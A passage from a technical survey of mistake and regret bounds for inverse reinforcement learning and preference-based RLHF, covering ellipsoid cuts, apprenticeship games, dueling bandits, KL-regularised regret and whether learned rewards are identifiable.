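With a single feature, the algorithm is a binary search. Suppose the feature is blocking a neighbour's car, its true weight is −0.9, and the learner knows only that the weight lies between −1 and 1. The nearer parking space blocks the neighbour but earns a task reward of 0.4, and the farther one is worth 0. The learner starts with an estimate of 0, so it chooses the nearer space, which is worth 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 to the person. With ε = 0.1, the person objects and takes the farther space. The learner discards every weight above 0 and moves its estimate to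 −0.5, the middle of what remains. (The demonstration actually shows that the weight is below −0.4, but the proof needs only the weaker fact.)

With d features, the learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and uses its centre c as the estimate. Each weight starts between −1 and 1, so the first ellipsoid is the ball of radius √d, the smallest one that covers this cube. Let y be the learner's proposal and x the person's demonstration. After a mistake,

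(w* + v)·(x − y) > ε and (c + v)·(x − y) ≤ 0.

Subtracting cancels the task weights and leaves (w* − c)·(x − y) > ε. The learner therefore discards every w for which (w − c)·(x − y) is negative. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that contains w*. By a standard result from linear programming, the new volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one. With ten features, each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4 per cent.

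The volume cannot shrink for ever, because the cuts never remove points too close to w*. For any discarded w, subtracting again gives (w* − w)·(x − y) > ε. Amin and colleagues scale the items so that the absolute values of each item's entries add up to at most 1, so those of x − y add up to at most 2. The left-hand side is then at most twice the largest absolute difference between matching entries of w* and w, so w differs from w* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry.

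A small cube around w*, reaching ε/2 in every direction, therefore survives every cut, at least where it overlaps the original cube. Even if w* sits in a corner, the overlap is a cube of side ε/2, which contains a ball of radius ε/4. The volume starts as that of a ball of radius √d and never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4, a ratio of (4√d/ε)ᵈ. After M mistakes,

M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), so M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

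In an environment with thirty states, fixing one state's reward at zero leaves 29 unknown weights, so the learner makes at most 9,348 mistakes at ε = 0.1, however many policies are available.

### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

Amin and colleagues also prove that any learner can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, they draw each hidden weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Every menu offers a choice between nothing and one unit of a single feature, so the learner must guess whether the sum of that feature's hidden weight and its known task weight is positive.

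Each phase of tasks goes through all d features once. In the first phase, the task weights are zero, and the learner has an even chance of guessing the sign of each hidden weight correctly. Suppose for simplicity that it then learns the sign. In the second phase, nature sets the task weight to −½ if the hidden weight is positive and to +½ if it is negative. The sum of the two weights now lies between −½ and ½ and is again equally likely to be positive or negative. Nature repeats this with ¼, ⅛ and so on, until a wrong guess is too small a mistake to count. This takes about log₂(1/ε) phases, and each adds at least d/4 mistakes on average.

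The full proof accounts for the learner getting slightly less information from silence than from a demonstration. With ten features and ε = 0.01, it gives five phases and a bound of 12.5 mistakes, compared with 1,571 from the ellipsoid bound.

The learner can avoid the extra factor of d in the ellipsoid bound by keeping the exact set of remaining weights and using its centroid, as in the centroid rule for the total shortfall. Each mistake then removes at least 1/e of the set's volume. The volume starts at that of a cube of side 2 and never falls below that of a cube of side ε/2, so the learner makes at most about 2.2d ln(4/ε) mistakes, or 130 in the same example. The right order is therefore d log(1/ε). The ellipsoid algorithm has a weaker guarantee, but its set is much simpler to store and update.

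### Learning from single journeys

So far, the person has judged each policy by its average result and demonstrated with an exact occupancy vector. Someone who watches a single journey sees neither, and the journey's result depends partly on luck, such as whether there is a traffic jam. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person judge individual actions. The person objects when an action is worth over ε less than the best action in that state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

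If the person demonstrated by making a fresh journey from the start, they might never reach the junction where the learner erred. Comparing the two journeys would also be biased in the learner's favor. Suppose the difficult junction lies beyond a bridge, and journeys go well when the bridge is open. The person would then object only to journeys on which the learner found the bridge open, but might find it closed on their own. Their journey could earn less than the learner's even though they drive better.

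So the person takes over in the state where the learner erred and continues for a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, 48 steps are enough, because discounting makes later rewards very small. A bad action in that state means that the learner's policy falls short of optimal by more than ε from there, since the policy can do no better after the action than optimal behaviour would. The earlier argument then applies, with that state as the start of the task.

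One journey is still a noisy sample of the person's policy, and a cut based on it might remove w*. The learner therefore collects a batch of mistakes, averages them and makes a single cut. Truncating the journeys and sampling noise may each use up a third of the margin ε, which leaves ε/3 for the volume argument. The noise in an average of n journeys shrinks like 1/√n, so the batch size must be of order 1/ε², times a logarithm. With high probability, the total number of mistakes is then of order d²/ε², up to logarithms.

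Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the original bound by about half for ten features, but it multiplies the batch size by at least 100. The learner also updates its estimate only when a batch is full, so a person might have to correct the same parking mistake hundreds of times before the estimate changes. If the outcome of every action is certain, there is no sampling noise and the learner can update after each mistake.

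### Converting between counts and totals

If the total shortfall never exceeds C, at most C/ε rounds can fall short by more than ε. The lowest known cap, 12.75√d from *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, assumes that weights and items both lie in the unit ball. In Amin and colleagues' setting, the items lie in the unit ball but the weights fill a cube, so w* can have length √d, which raises the cap to 12.75d. The known task weights cancel here too, so they don't change the cap.

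In these common units, the guarantees on the number of mistakes are:

| Features d | Tolerance ε | Ellipsoid algorithm | Centroid rule | Cap of 12.75d, divided by ε | Any learner, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,064 | 80 | 1,275 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 130 | 12,750 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,027 | 804 | 12,750 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 167,539 | 1,306 | 127,500 | 125 |

Dividing a cap on total regret by ε allows for the worst case, in which every mistake is only just large enough to count. The resulting bound grows like 1/ε, while the bounds from volume arguments grow only like log(1/ε).

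Conversely, limiting the count at one tolerance does not limit the total regret. After a second mistake, the parking learner's estimate might be −0.75. If the nearer space then earns 0.85 every day, the learner takes it every day and truly falls short by 0.05 each time. The person never objects, and after 1,000 days the total is 50. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) describes the same weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning, where algorithms designed for one tolerance often stop learning once they reach it. The paper also points out that regret does not distinguish a few severe complications of a medical treatment from many mild side effects.

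Counting at every tolerance at once repairs the conversion. Let N(u) be the number of rounds with a shortfall above u. A round with a shortfall of 0.3 counts towards N(u) for every u below 0.3, so it adds exactly 0.3 to the area under N. The total shortfall is therefore

∫ N(u) du.

In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) uses this integral to relate the two kinds of guarantee, with N(u) capped at the number of rounds.

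For example, suppose the largest possible shortfall is 1 and a learner makes at most 1/ε² mistakes at a single tolerance ε. Its total shortfall after T rounds is then at most 1/ε² + εT. Choosing ε = T^(−1/3) makes this bound 2T^(2/3), or 20,000 after a million rounds. If the number of mistakes N(u) is at most 1/u² at every tolerance u in the same run, integrating N(u) from 0 to 1 gives a bound of 2√T − 1, or 1,999.

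The ellipsoid proof does not give a count at every tolerance, because if the person also objected to tiny mistakes, a cut for a shortfall of 0.001 could pass within about 0.0005 of w* and remove part of the cube that the proof relies on. Dewasurendra's vote gives a count at every tolerance. This count grows only like d log(1/u), and the area under that curve is finite, so the total is bounded.

A cap on total regret alone is weaker than such counts. A cap of C = 100 implies that at most C/u tasks have a shortfall greater than u, but integrating these counts over T = 1,000,000 rounds gives a total of C(1 + ln(T/C)), or about 1,021, which is ten times the original cap. A cap also allows the learner to keep making wrong recommendations forever, because infinitely many tiny shortfalls can have a finite sum.

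Dann and colleagues prove that in ordinary reinforcement learning, no algorithm can achieve both slowly growing expected regret and, at small tolerances, a finite number of noticeable mistakes on every problem with two actions and random payoffs. An algorithm whose regret grows slowly has to keep trying the action that looks worse, in case it is better. An IRL learner does not need to do this because the demonstrator reveals the best choice whatever the learner did.

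### Whether a person can check every policy

All of these mistake bounds for repeated IRL require someone to examine each proposal and object whenever it is bad enough. Amin and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that the person only has to answer yes or no, and that a flaw the person misses arguably should not count as a mistake.

Their second argument is plausible when the mistake is a matter of taste, but not when it is a flaw that causes trouble later. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 10 of 36 cases in the first round. After seeing how their first solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of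 35 cases in the second. They rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the defect.

If the person misses some mistakes, the ellipsoid proof still holds, but it limits the number of objections to M, not the number of mistakes. If the person catches each mistake with probability at least p, the expected total number of mistakes is at most M/p. At the first round's catch rate of 28 per cent, that is 3.6M. However, the rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, and the learner can repeat without limit any kind of mistake that the person never catches.

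The study probably overstates how hard it is to notice mistakes when the preferences are simpler. A commuter can tell at once that a route is unpleasant, whereas the participants had to find errors in code they had not written. But judging a policy is harder than judging a route, because the person has to consider what the policy would do in situations that have not come up.

People who check frequently may also start to do it out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement from August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these are probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how many bad actions users approve, and Anthropic cited it to argue for fewer prompts. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users stop approving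 each step but interrupt more often during complex tasks. They intervene when something looks wrong, as in repeated IRL, but they no longer examine everything.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of human checking. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games for four hours and block disastrous actions, then trained a program to imitate those decisions. This method prevented every disaster when the disasters were simple to recognize, but they estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

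Another approach is to make the learner responsible for asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor before it acts. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Even so, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, their algorithm's total regret and its rate of questions both approach zero.

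The person can also skip the checking and make every decision themselves, as the commuter does by driving to work. Dewasurendra's vote then limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance, even though nobody tells the learner when it makes one. This suits a commuter who has to drive anyway, but not one who wanted the learner to do the parking.

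## Measuring a learner that acts for itself against the best policy

In most of the settings so far, the commuter's choice reveals the best route whatever the learner recommended. A learner that drives the car itself learns only about the roads it takes. If it never tries the coast road, it never discovers where that road leads or whether the commuter would enjoy it. So it has to explore, and every bad drive adds to its regret.

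Researchers compare a learner that acts for itself with either the demonstrator or the best policy under the true reward. The first comparison uses the candidate reward under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. In the second, the learner infers the true reward by asking a person to compare its attempts.

### A game against the least favourable reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set up a game between two players. One picks a policy, and the other tries to find a reward under which that policy does badly compared with the demonstrator. A policy that does well compared with the demonstrator under every candidate reward also does well under the true one, so the learner doesn't need to know which candidate is the true reward.

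Let μ(π) be the discounted average of each feature under policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let μ_E be the same for the demonstrator. The candidate weights w are non-negative and add up to one. In the algorithm that Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) describe in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, the reward player commits to wₜ in round t using multiplicative weights, a no-regret method, and the policy player answers with the best policy πₜ for wₜ. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, list this algorithm with the roles swapped, which also works: a no-regret policy player faces a reward player who always answers with the worst reward.

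Since πₜ is the best policy for wₜ, it does at least as well as the demonstrator's under those weights:

wₜ·(μ(πₜ) − μ_E) ≥ 0.

The reward player wants the total of these numbers to be small. Its no-regret guarantee says that the total exceeds what any fixed w would have given by at most its regret R. Hence, for every w,

Σ w·(μ(πₜ) − μ_E) ≥ Σ wₜ·(μ(πₜ) − μ_E) − R ≥ −R.

Dividing by T shows that a driver who picks one of the T policies at random before setting out, and sticks to it, does at most R/T worse on average than the demonstrator. This holds for every w, including the true weights.

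With multiplicative weights, R is at most √(2T ln d) for d features and T rounds. For ten features, 461 rounds are enough to bring the averaged policy within 0.1 of the demonstrator. Shani and colleagues give the number of rounds needed for an error of ε as order log d/ε², compared with (d/ε²) log(d/ε) for Abbeel and Ng's earlier projection algorithm.

The averaged policy may beat the demonstrator. Suppose the commuter always takes a route with features (0.5, 0.3) and has overlooked one with (0.6, 0.5). The overlooked route is better by at least 0.1 under every candidate w, so the policy player gains at least 0.1 in each round, and the averaged policy beats the commuter by at least 0.1 − R/T. This works only because the learner knows in advance that speed and comfort are both good.

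### Learning the roads at the same time

Those 461 rounds are rounds of computation. The learner needs the transition probabilities, and it solves a whole MDP in each round. Shani and colleagues drop both requirements. Their learner starts with N recorded journeys of the demonstrator and then drives K journeys of its own, each H steps long, through an environment with S states, A actions and unknown transitions. They use costs instead of rewards and allow any cost between 0 and 1 for each step, state and action. The regret is

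max over c of Σ [cost of the learner's policy in journey k under c − cost of the demonstrator's policy under c].

After each journey, both players make one small update. The policy player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−αQ), where α is a step size and Q is the estimated cost of taking that action and continuing the journey, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The cost player raises the cost wherever the learner goes more often than the demonstrator did and lowers it wherever the learner goes less often. To encourage exploration, the learner subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so an unfamiliar road gets a low estimated cost until the learner has driven it a few times.

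The proof splits the regret into three parts. The cost player does nearly as well as the best fixed cost c, up to its own regret. The policy player does nearly as well as the demonstrator's policy would against the same sequence of costs, up to its own regret. And the argument swaps the true demonstrator for the recorded one and back again, which adds at most 2K times the largest error in cost that N recordings can cause. Up to constants and logarithms, the total is

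√(H⁴S²AK) + K√(H³SA/N).

The last term is proportional to K, so with a fixed set of recordings the average regret may not fall to zero, however long the learner drives. The whole bound grows like √K only if N grows in proportion to K.

Making the bound small also takes a lot of data. With 20 junctions, two possible turns at each and journeys of ten steps, the regret per journey can't exceed 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term falls to 1 per journey after 8 million journeys, and the second falls to 1 per journey with 40,000 recordings.

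Shani and colleagues tested the exploration bonus in a small environment, averaging over 400 random seeds. Regret was consistently lower with the bonus, for every number of recordings they tried, and also when the learner used the recordings to estimate the transitions beforehand. More recordings reduced the regret down to a floor. (The paper attributes this floor to the second term of the bound, but that term disappears as N grows, so the learner's own exploration is the likelier cause.)

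They also built a neural-network version for simulated robots and gave it ten recorded trajectories per task. It outperformed GAIL, an imitation method that trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Costs that were linear in the features did almost as well as neural ones. The theorem covers only the small-environment algorithm, so it does not guarantee these results.

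The cost player looks for differences between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's, whether or not they affect the true reward, so its choices are not a running estimate of what the demonstrator wants. Suppose two petrol stations are identical and the demonstrator happens to use the one on the left. If the learner uses the one on the right, the cost player assigns a high cost to the right-hand station, although the demonstrator has nothing against it. In Syed and Schapire's game, the average of the reward player's choices does eventually make the demonstrator's policy nearly optimal, provided no policy beats the demonstrator under every candidate reward. This does not show that the average is close to the true reward, because the all-zero reward, if the class includes it, makes every policy optimal without any learning.

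### Whether an imitator needs to explore

A learner that only has to copy a demonstrator can benefit from exploring when it has few recordings. Bad luck can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, and it then has to know how to get back. With unlimited recordings, exploring would be wasteful, because the learner could read off what the demonstrator does in every state they visit and would have zero regret.

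Swamy and colleagues prove that in some environments, standard IRL algorithms need on the order of Aᴴ interactions before the gap between the learner's value and the demonstrator's falls to half the best possible value. With two possible turns at each of 30 junctions, that is about a billion interactions. This is compatible with the bound for online apprenticeship learning, because if every sequence of turns leads to a new place, the number of states S is exponential in H.

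Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice runs in states from the demonstrator's recordings, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a real road. The learner then doesn't have to find those states by itself, and the number of interactions per iteration is polynomial. But small errors can compound, so an average training error of ε per step can become a total shortfall of order εH² over H steps. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, εH² is 100, when total rewards lie between −100 and 100. Swamy and colleagues therefore mix these resets with ordinary starts, and found the mixture more efficient than standard IRL on simulated control tasks.

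### Learning from comparisons

If the commuter drives badly in ways that only some candidate rewards penalize, a learner that has to do well under all of them can't safely improve on the commuter. To aim for the best policy under the true reward, it needs other information about that reward. It could ask for a score out of ten, but people usually find it easier to say which of two things they prefer.

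Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, trace the theory back to work on dueling bandits by Yue and colleagues. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. A common measure of regret is the average probability that the best option would beat each pick, minus one half. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the regret is 0.15. Regret is zero only if the learner picks the best option twice, in which case it learns nothing from the comparison.

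The Bradley–Terry model connects these wins to a reward. It says that a beats b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

With two options, this is the same choice rule that DARKO uses, so noisy comparisons provide information about the scale of the reward, which an infallible demonstrator's choices never do. Adding the same constant to both rewards still doesn't change the choice probabilities.

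### How optimism gives square-root regret

Suppose the reward is linear, with true weights w*. The learner fits an estimate ŵ to the comparisons so far and builds a confidence ellipsoid around it that contains w* with high probability. Let V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where each x is the difference in features between two items that the person has compared. If the ellipsoid contains w*, the estimated value of a new difference x is off by at most βs(x), where s(x) = √(x·V⁻¹x) and β sets the size of the ellipsoid. As in the second-order perceptron, s(x) shrinks in directions that the learner has tested often.

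Optimism means giving every item the benefit of the doubt. The learner keeps an item a in play as long as, for each rival b, some reward in the confidence set makes a at least as good as b:

ŵ·(a − b) + βs(a − b) ≥ 0.

The best item a* always passes this test, because the left-hand side is at least its true advantage over b. Among the items still in play, the learner asks the person to compare the two whose difference is most uncertain. Let sₜ be that uncertainty. For either of the two, call it a,

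w*·(a* − a) ≤ ŵ·(a* − a) + βs(a* − a) ≤ 2βs(a* − a) ≤ 2βsₜ.

The middle step holds because a passed the test against a*, and the last because no pair in play is more uncertain than the chosen one. So the regret is at most 2β Σ sₜ. The determinant argument for the second-order perceptron shows that Σ sₜ² is only of order d log T. But here the sum is of sₜ itself, and the best that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives is

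Σ sₜ ≤ √(T Σ sₜ²),

which is of order √(dT log T).

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee extended comparisons from single items to whole trajectories in *Dueling RL* (2021). The person watches two trajectories and says which was better, so x becomes the difference between their summed features. When the transitions are unknown, the learner must also explore the environment to predict which trajectories a policy will produce. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 bound of κd√T for such comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, and a later bound of d³√(κT) for a learner that explores by adding randomness to its estimates.

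The factor κ measures how little the learner can learn from a lopsided comparison. If one journey wins almost every time, the results look the same whether its lead in reward is large or enormous. κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward differences. It is about 4 when all rewards are nearly equal, 150 when they can differ by 5, and 22,000 when they can differ by 10.

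### Language models and the exponential factor

Developers of large language models use the same kind of feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two responses to a prompt, a person marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on a reward fitted to these judgements. In the online version, the current model generates the new responses, so exploration matters here too.

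Exponential factors like κ are a serious problem in this setting because one response is often clearly better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm whose guarantee does not depend exponentially on the range of rewards. This disproves a conjecture that such dependence might be unavoidable.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the trouble with some earlier algorithms was in the algorithms and not just in their proofs. They use three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. An optimistic learner called VPO draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy. If the good response doesn't come up early on, the policy keeps favouring the two bad ones, on the grounds that their value relative to the good one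 is uncertain. But then it compares them with each other, which does nothing to reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16 per cent, the learner falls short by at least 1/2 in every round after the first until the number of rounds is exponential in the reward range divided by β. (From here on, β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model.)

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures uncertainty relative to the current policy. For a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of responses, they prove regret of order √T when β = 0. With a penalty (β > 0), and under an assumption about how far human preferences depart from the original model, the regret has order T^((β+1)/(β+2)). All other factors are polynomial.

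### Why a penalty can make regret logarithmic

Nearly all RLHF in practice uses such a penalty. One reason is that a policy optimized hard against a learned reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = average reward under π − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and η = 1/β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The best policy under this objective chooses each response a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(ηr(a)).

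Substituting this best penalized policy π* into the formula for J gives, for any policy π,

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) KL(π‖π*).

Suppose the learner uses the best penalized policy for an estimated reward that is off by e(a) on response a. A second-order Taylor expansion shows that its shortfall is exactly η/2 times the variance of e under a policy between the learner's and π*, so the shortfall depends on the square of the error.

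When the routes' rewards differ by 0.2, η = 10 and the reference policy chooses each route equally often, the best penalized policy sends the commuter down the pleasant route 88 per cent of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.1 has a penalized shortfall of 0.0083. Halving the error, with an estimate of 0.15, reduces the shortfall to 0.0017, about a fifth as much. A learner without the penalty always picks one route, and in the worst case a small error makes it choose the wrong one and lose as much reward as the size of the error.

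The penalty replaces Σ sₜ in the regret bound with Σ sₜ², which grows only like log T. Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic bound of this kind for ordinary online learning, using an optimistic learner that observes noisy rewards. Earlier proofs dropped the penalty terms and so gave √T bounds.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended logarithmic regret to comparisons without using optimism. The learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, refits the reward, and moves to the best penalized policy for the new estimate. This greedy method works because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability of every response within a factor of e^η of its probability under the reference, so the learner never completely stops trying any response that the reference policy would try.

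That factor also appears in the bound, and it can be very large. Li and Yan report that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was around 0.01 to 0.02. For β = 0.02, η is 50 and e^η is about 5 × 10²¹. If we ignore the other factors, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than Li and Yan's only after about 10⁴³ comparisons. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism, but they set η to 1, which makes the factor about 2.7.

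The three bounds below, from 2025, are for penalized objectives and omit constants and smaller logarithms. M is the number of candidate rewards or preference models, and D is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all the old data can still predict new data badly.

| Result | Feedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Noisy rewards | ηD log(MT) |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | e^η D log(MT) |
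| Li and Yan | Comparisons | T^((β+1)/(β+2)), polynomial in the other quantities |

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026) removes D from the regret of the greedy method. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) show that any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, gives regret of order (log T)², provided the available items vary enough in their features. Their model also allows cyclic preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. No single reward can explain these, so they measure regret against the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

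*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nearly determines how fast regret grows for a fixed list of A actions with noisy rewards. With a strong penalty, regret is at most of order ηA log² T, compared with ηA² log² T from the bound of Zhao and colleagues, and no learner can do better than order ηA log T. As the penalty weakens, the rate returns to √(AT), the rate without a penalty, once η reaches about √(T/A), which is 316 for ten actions and a million rounds.

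However, logarithmic penalized regret is measured against a weaker policy than ordinary regret is. With η = 10, the best penalized policy takes the fast route on 12 per cent of mornings. A learner that matches it has no penalized regret but loses about 0.024 per morning compared with always taking the pleasant route, or 238 over 10,000 mornings. With η = 1, the total loss is about 900. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalized regret might not have the best ordinary regret. Whether this matters depends on whether the penalty reflects something the developer wants, such as keeping a model's varied style, or only serves to make training stable.

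### Asking only when unsure

A learner that acts for itself can also ask the demonstrator what they would do. Each question takes up the demonstrator's time, so the aim is to keep both regret and the number of questions low. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, bound both for a demonstrator whose answers are noisy. They measure regret against the policy that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action, which may not be the best policy under the true reward.

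For a single decision with two actions, left and right, let f*(x) be the probability that the demonstrator says "right" in situation x minus the probability that they say "left". The learner has an estimate fₜ(x) and a bound Δₜ on its error. It takes the action that its estimate favours, and asks the demonstrator only if |fₜ(x)| ≤ Δₜ, when the sign of f*(x) is still uncertain.

If the learner doesn't ask, its action agrees with the comparator's, because the error is too small to change the sign. (The printed proof sketch has this the wrong way round.) If it asks and its action was wrong, then fₜ and f* have opposite signs, so the loss |f*| is at most |f* − fₜ|. Now fix any ε above 0. The T_ε rounds in which |f*| is at most ε contribute at most εT_ε to the regret. In any other mistaken round |f* − fₜ| is greater than ε, so the loss is at most (f* − fₜ)²/ε. The squared errors in rounds with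 questions add up to roughly C, the regret of the regression method that produces the estimates. Up to constants and logarithms,

regret ≤ εT_ε + C/ε, and questions ≤ T_ε + CD/ε²,

where D is again an eluder dimension.

For 1,000 candidate models, C is about 7. If the demonstrator always favours one action by at least 0.2 and D is 10, the regret is of order 35 and the number of questions of order 1,700, however many rounds there are. If the gap is only 0.1, the regret doubles and the number of questions quadruples.

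A learner can't always keep its regret low by asking only a few questions. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions has regret of at least √T on some problem, even though the demonstrator's preferences are clear throughout.

The method extends to sequences of H decisions, where one wrong action changes every later situation. A demonstrator may be confident in familiar situations but unsure in the unusual ones a learner reaches. The extended bound counts only the steps where the demonstrator is unsure along the comparator policy's path, so uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect it. Being able to ask the demonstrator questions matters greatly, because learning from noisy recordings alone requires on the order of 2ᴴ sequences for some problems. That is over a billion for 30 steps, even if the demonstrator clearly favours the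 right action at every step. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner performed as well as methods that ask at every step, while asking far fewer questions.

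## Whether vanishing regret means that the true reward has been learned

Suppose every menu offers the commuter the same two routes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A learner with weights (0, 1) recommends the pleasant route every morning. The commuter, whose true weights are (0.6, 0.8), always takes it, so the learner has no regret. Then roadworks halve the comfort of the pleasant route, which becomes (0, 0.5). The learner values the two routes at 0 and 0.5, so it still recommends the pleasant one. The routes are now worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the commuter, so the recommendation falls short by 0.2.

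The commuter's choices on the old menu show only that comfort weighs at least as much as speed. If neither weight is negative, the weight vector could point anywhere in a 45-degree arc, and only 18 degrees of that arc lead to the right recommendation on the new menu.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cai and colleagues aim only for recommendations about as good as the demonstrator's and call the true weights "anyway out of reach", because no data can separate weights that lead to the same choices. If the commuter keeps driving, the new menu is one more round in which the learner loses 0.2 and updates its weights, and the cap on its total shortfall still holds. The shopping simulations of Bärmann and colleagues support this view, since the recommendations became nearly perfect while the learned values were still some way from the true ones.

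Amin and colleagues disagree, arguing that if a learner has not identified the reward, it is unclear how well or safely it will act when it uses its estimate in other tasks. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) gives two reasons to want the reward itself. It helps to explain what the demonstrator wanted, and engineers can use it to train an agent for changed conditions. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the demonstrator will still be there to correct the learner when the menus change.

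### How far off the estimate may be

The learner with the lowest known cap on total shortfall comes with almost no guarantee about its weights. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* bounds the squared distance between the estimated and true weights by (17/8)R², where R is the greatest length the true weights can have. The learner starts at zero, where the squared distance is at most R², so the guarantee after a million rounds is weaker than the one that holds at the start. With R = 1, the bound allows a distance of 1.46, so it does not exclude the estimate (−0.24, −0.32), which points directly opposite the true weights.

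The proof contains a more informative inequality. With rₜ = (wₜ − w*)·uₜ as before, and α = R/(3√d),

α Σ rₜ + |w_{T+1} − w*|² ≤ (17/8)R².

The more the learner has lost, the closer its estimate must be to the true weights. The inequality guarantees that the estimate is less than R away only once Σ rₜ exceeds 3.375√d R, a little over half its upper bound. If the demonstrator's choices never contradict the learner, it has nothing to learn from, so low regret is no evidence that its weights are right.

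### Which ambiguities change decisions

Several changes to a reward leave the demonstrator's behaviour as it was. They differ in what it takes to make them matter.

| Ambiguity | Altered reward | Harmless as long as | Can mislead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | c × r, with c > 0 | The learner uses the reward on its own | Somebody adds another reward in fixed units |
| Constant | r + c | Every option lasts equally long | Some journeys end sooner than others |
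| Potential shaping | r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) | The transitions stay the same | The transitions change |
| Untaken actions | r(s, a) − A(s, a), with A ≥ 0 | The demonstrator's usual action remains available | That action disappears |
| Unvisited states | Anything at all | Nobody can reach those states | A new road or starting point leads there |

The weights (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) differ only in scale and agree on every menu, but they can disagree once another reward is added. Suppose an employer offers the commuter a bonus worth 0.5 for taking the fast route. Under the true weights, (0.6, 0.8), the fast route is now worth 1.1 and beats the pleasant one at 0.8. Under (6, 8), it is worth 6.5 and loses to the pleasant one at 8. Repeated IRL adds a known task reward in the same way, so a learner in that setting needs the scale of the weights as well as their direction.

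Adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by c, because the entries of an occupancy vector add up to one. Amin and colleagues prove that this would be the only ambiguity left if we could watch the person in every possible task. Suppose r and r′ differ by something other than a constant, so that r − r′ is higher in some state j than in some state i. Set the task reward to −r′, which cancels r′ and makes every policy optimal under it. Let one action in i keep the person there and the other move them to j for good. Under r, staying in i is a mistake, so this task distinguishes the two rewards.

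In the commuter example, the learner's estimate (0, 1) comes from subtracting 0.6 from both true weights, (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying the results by five. Neither step changes the ranking of items on the old menu, where each item's entries add up to one and the subtraction therefore lowers every value by 0.6. On the new menu, the entries of the pleasant route, (0, 0.5), add up to only 0.5. The subtraction therefore lowers its value by only 0.3 but still lowers the fast route's by 0.6, which is enough to reverse their order.

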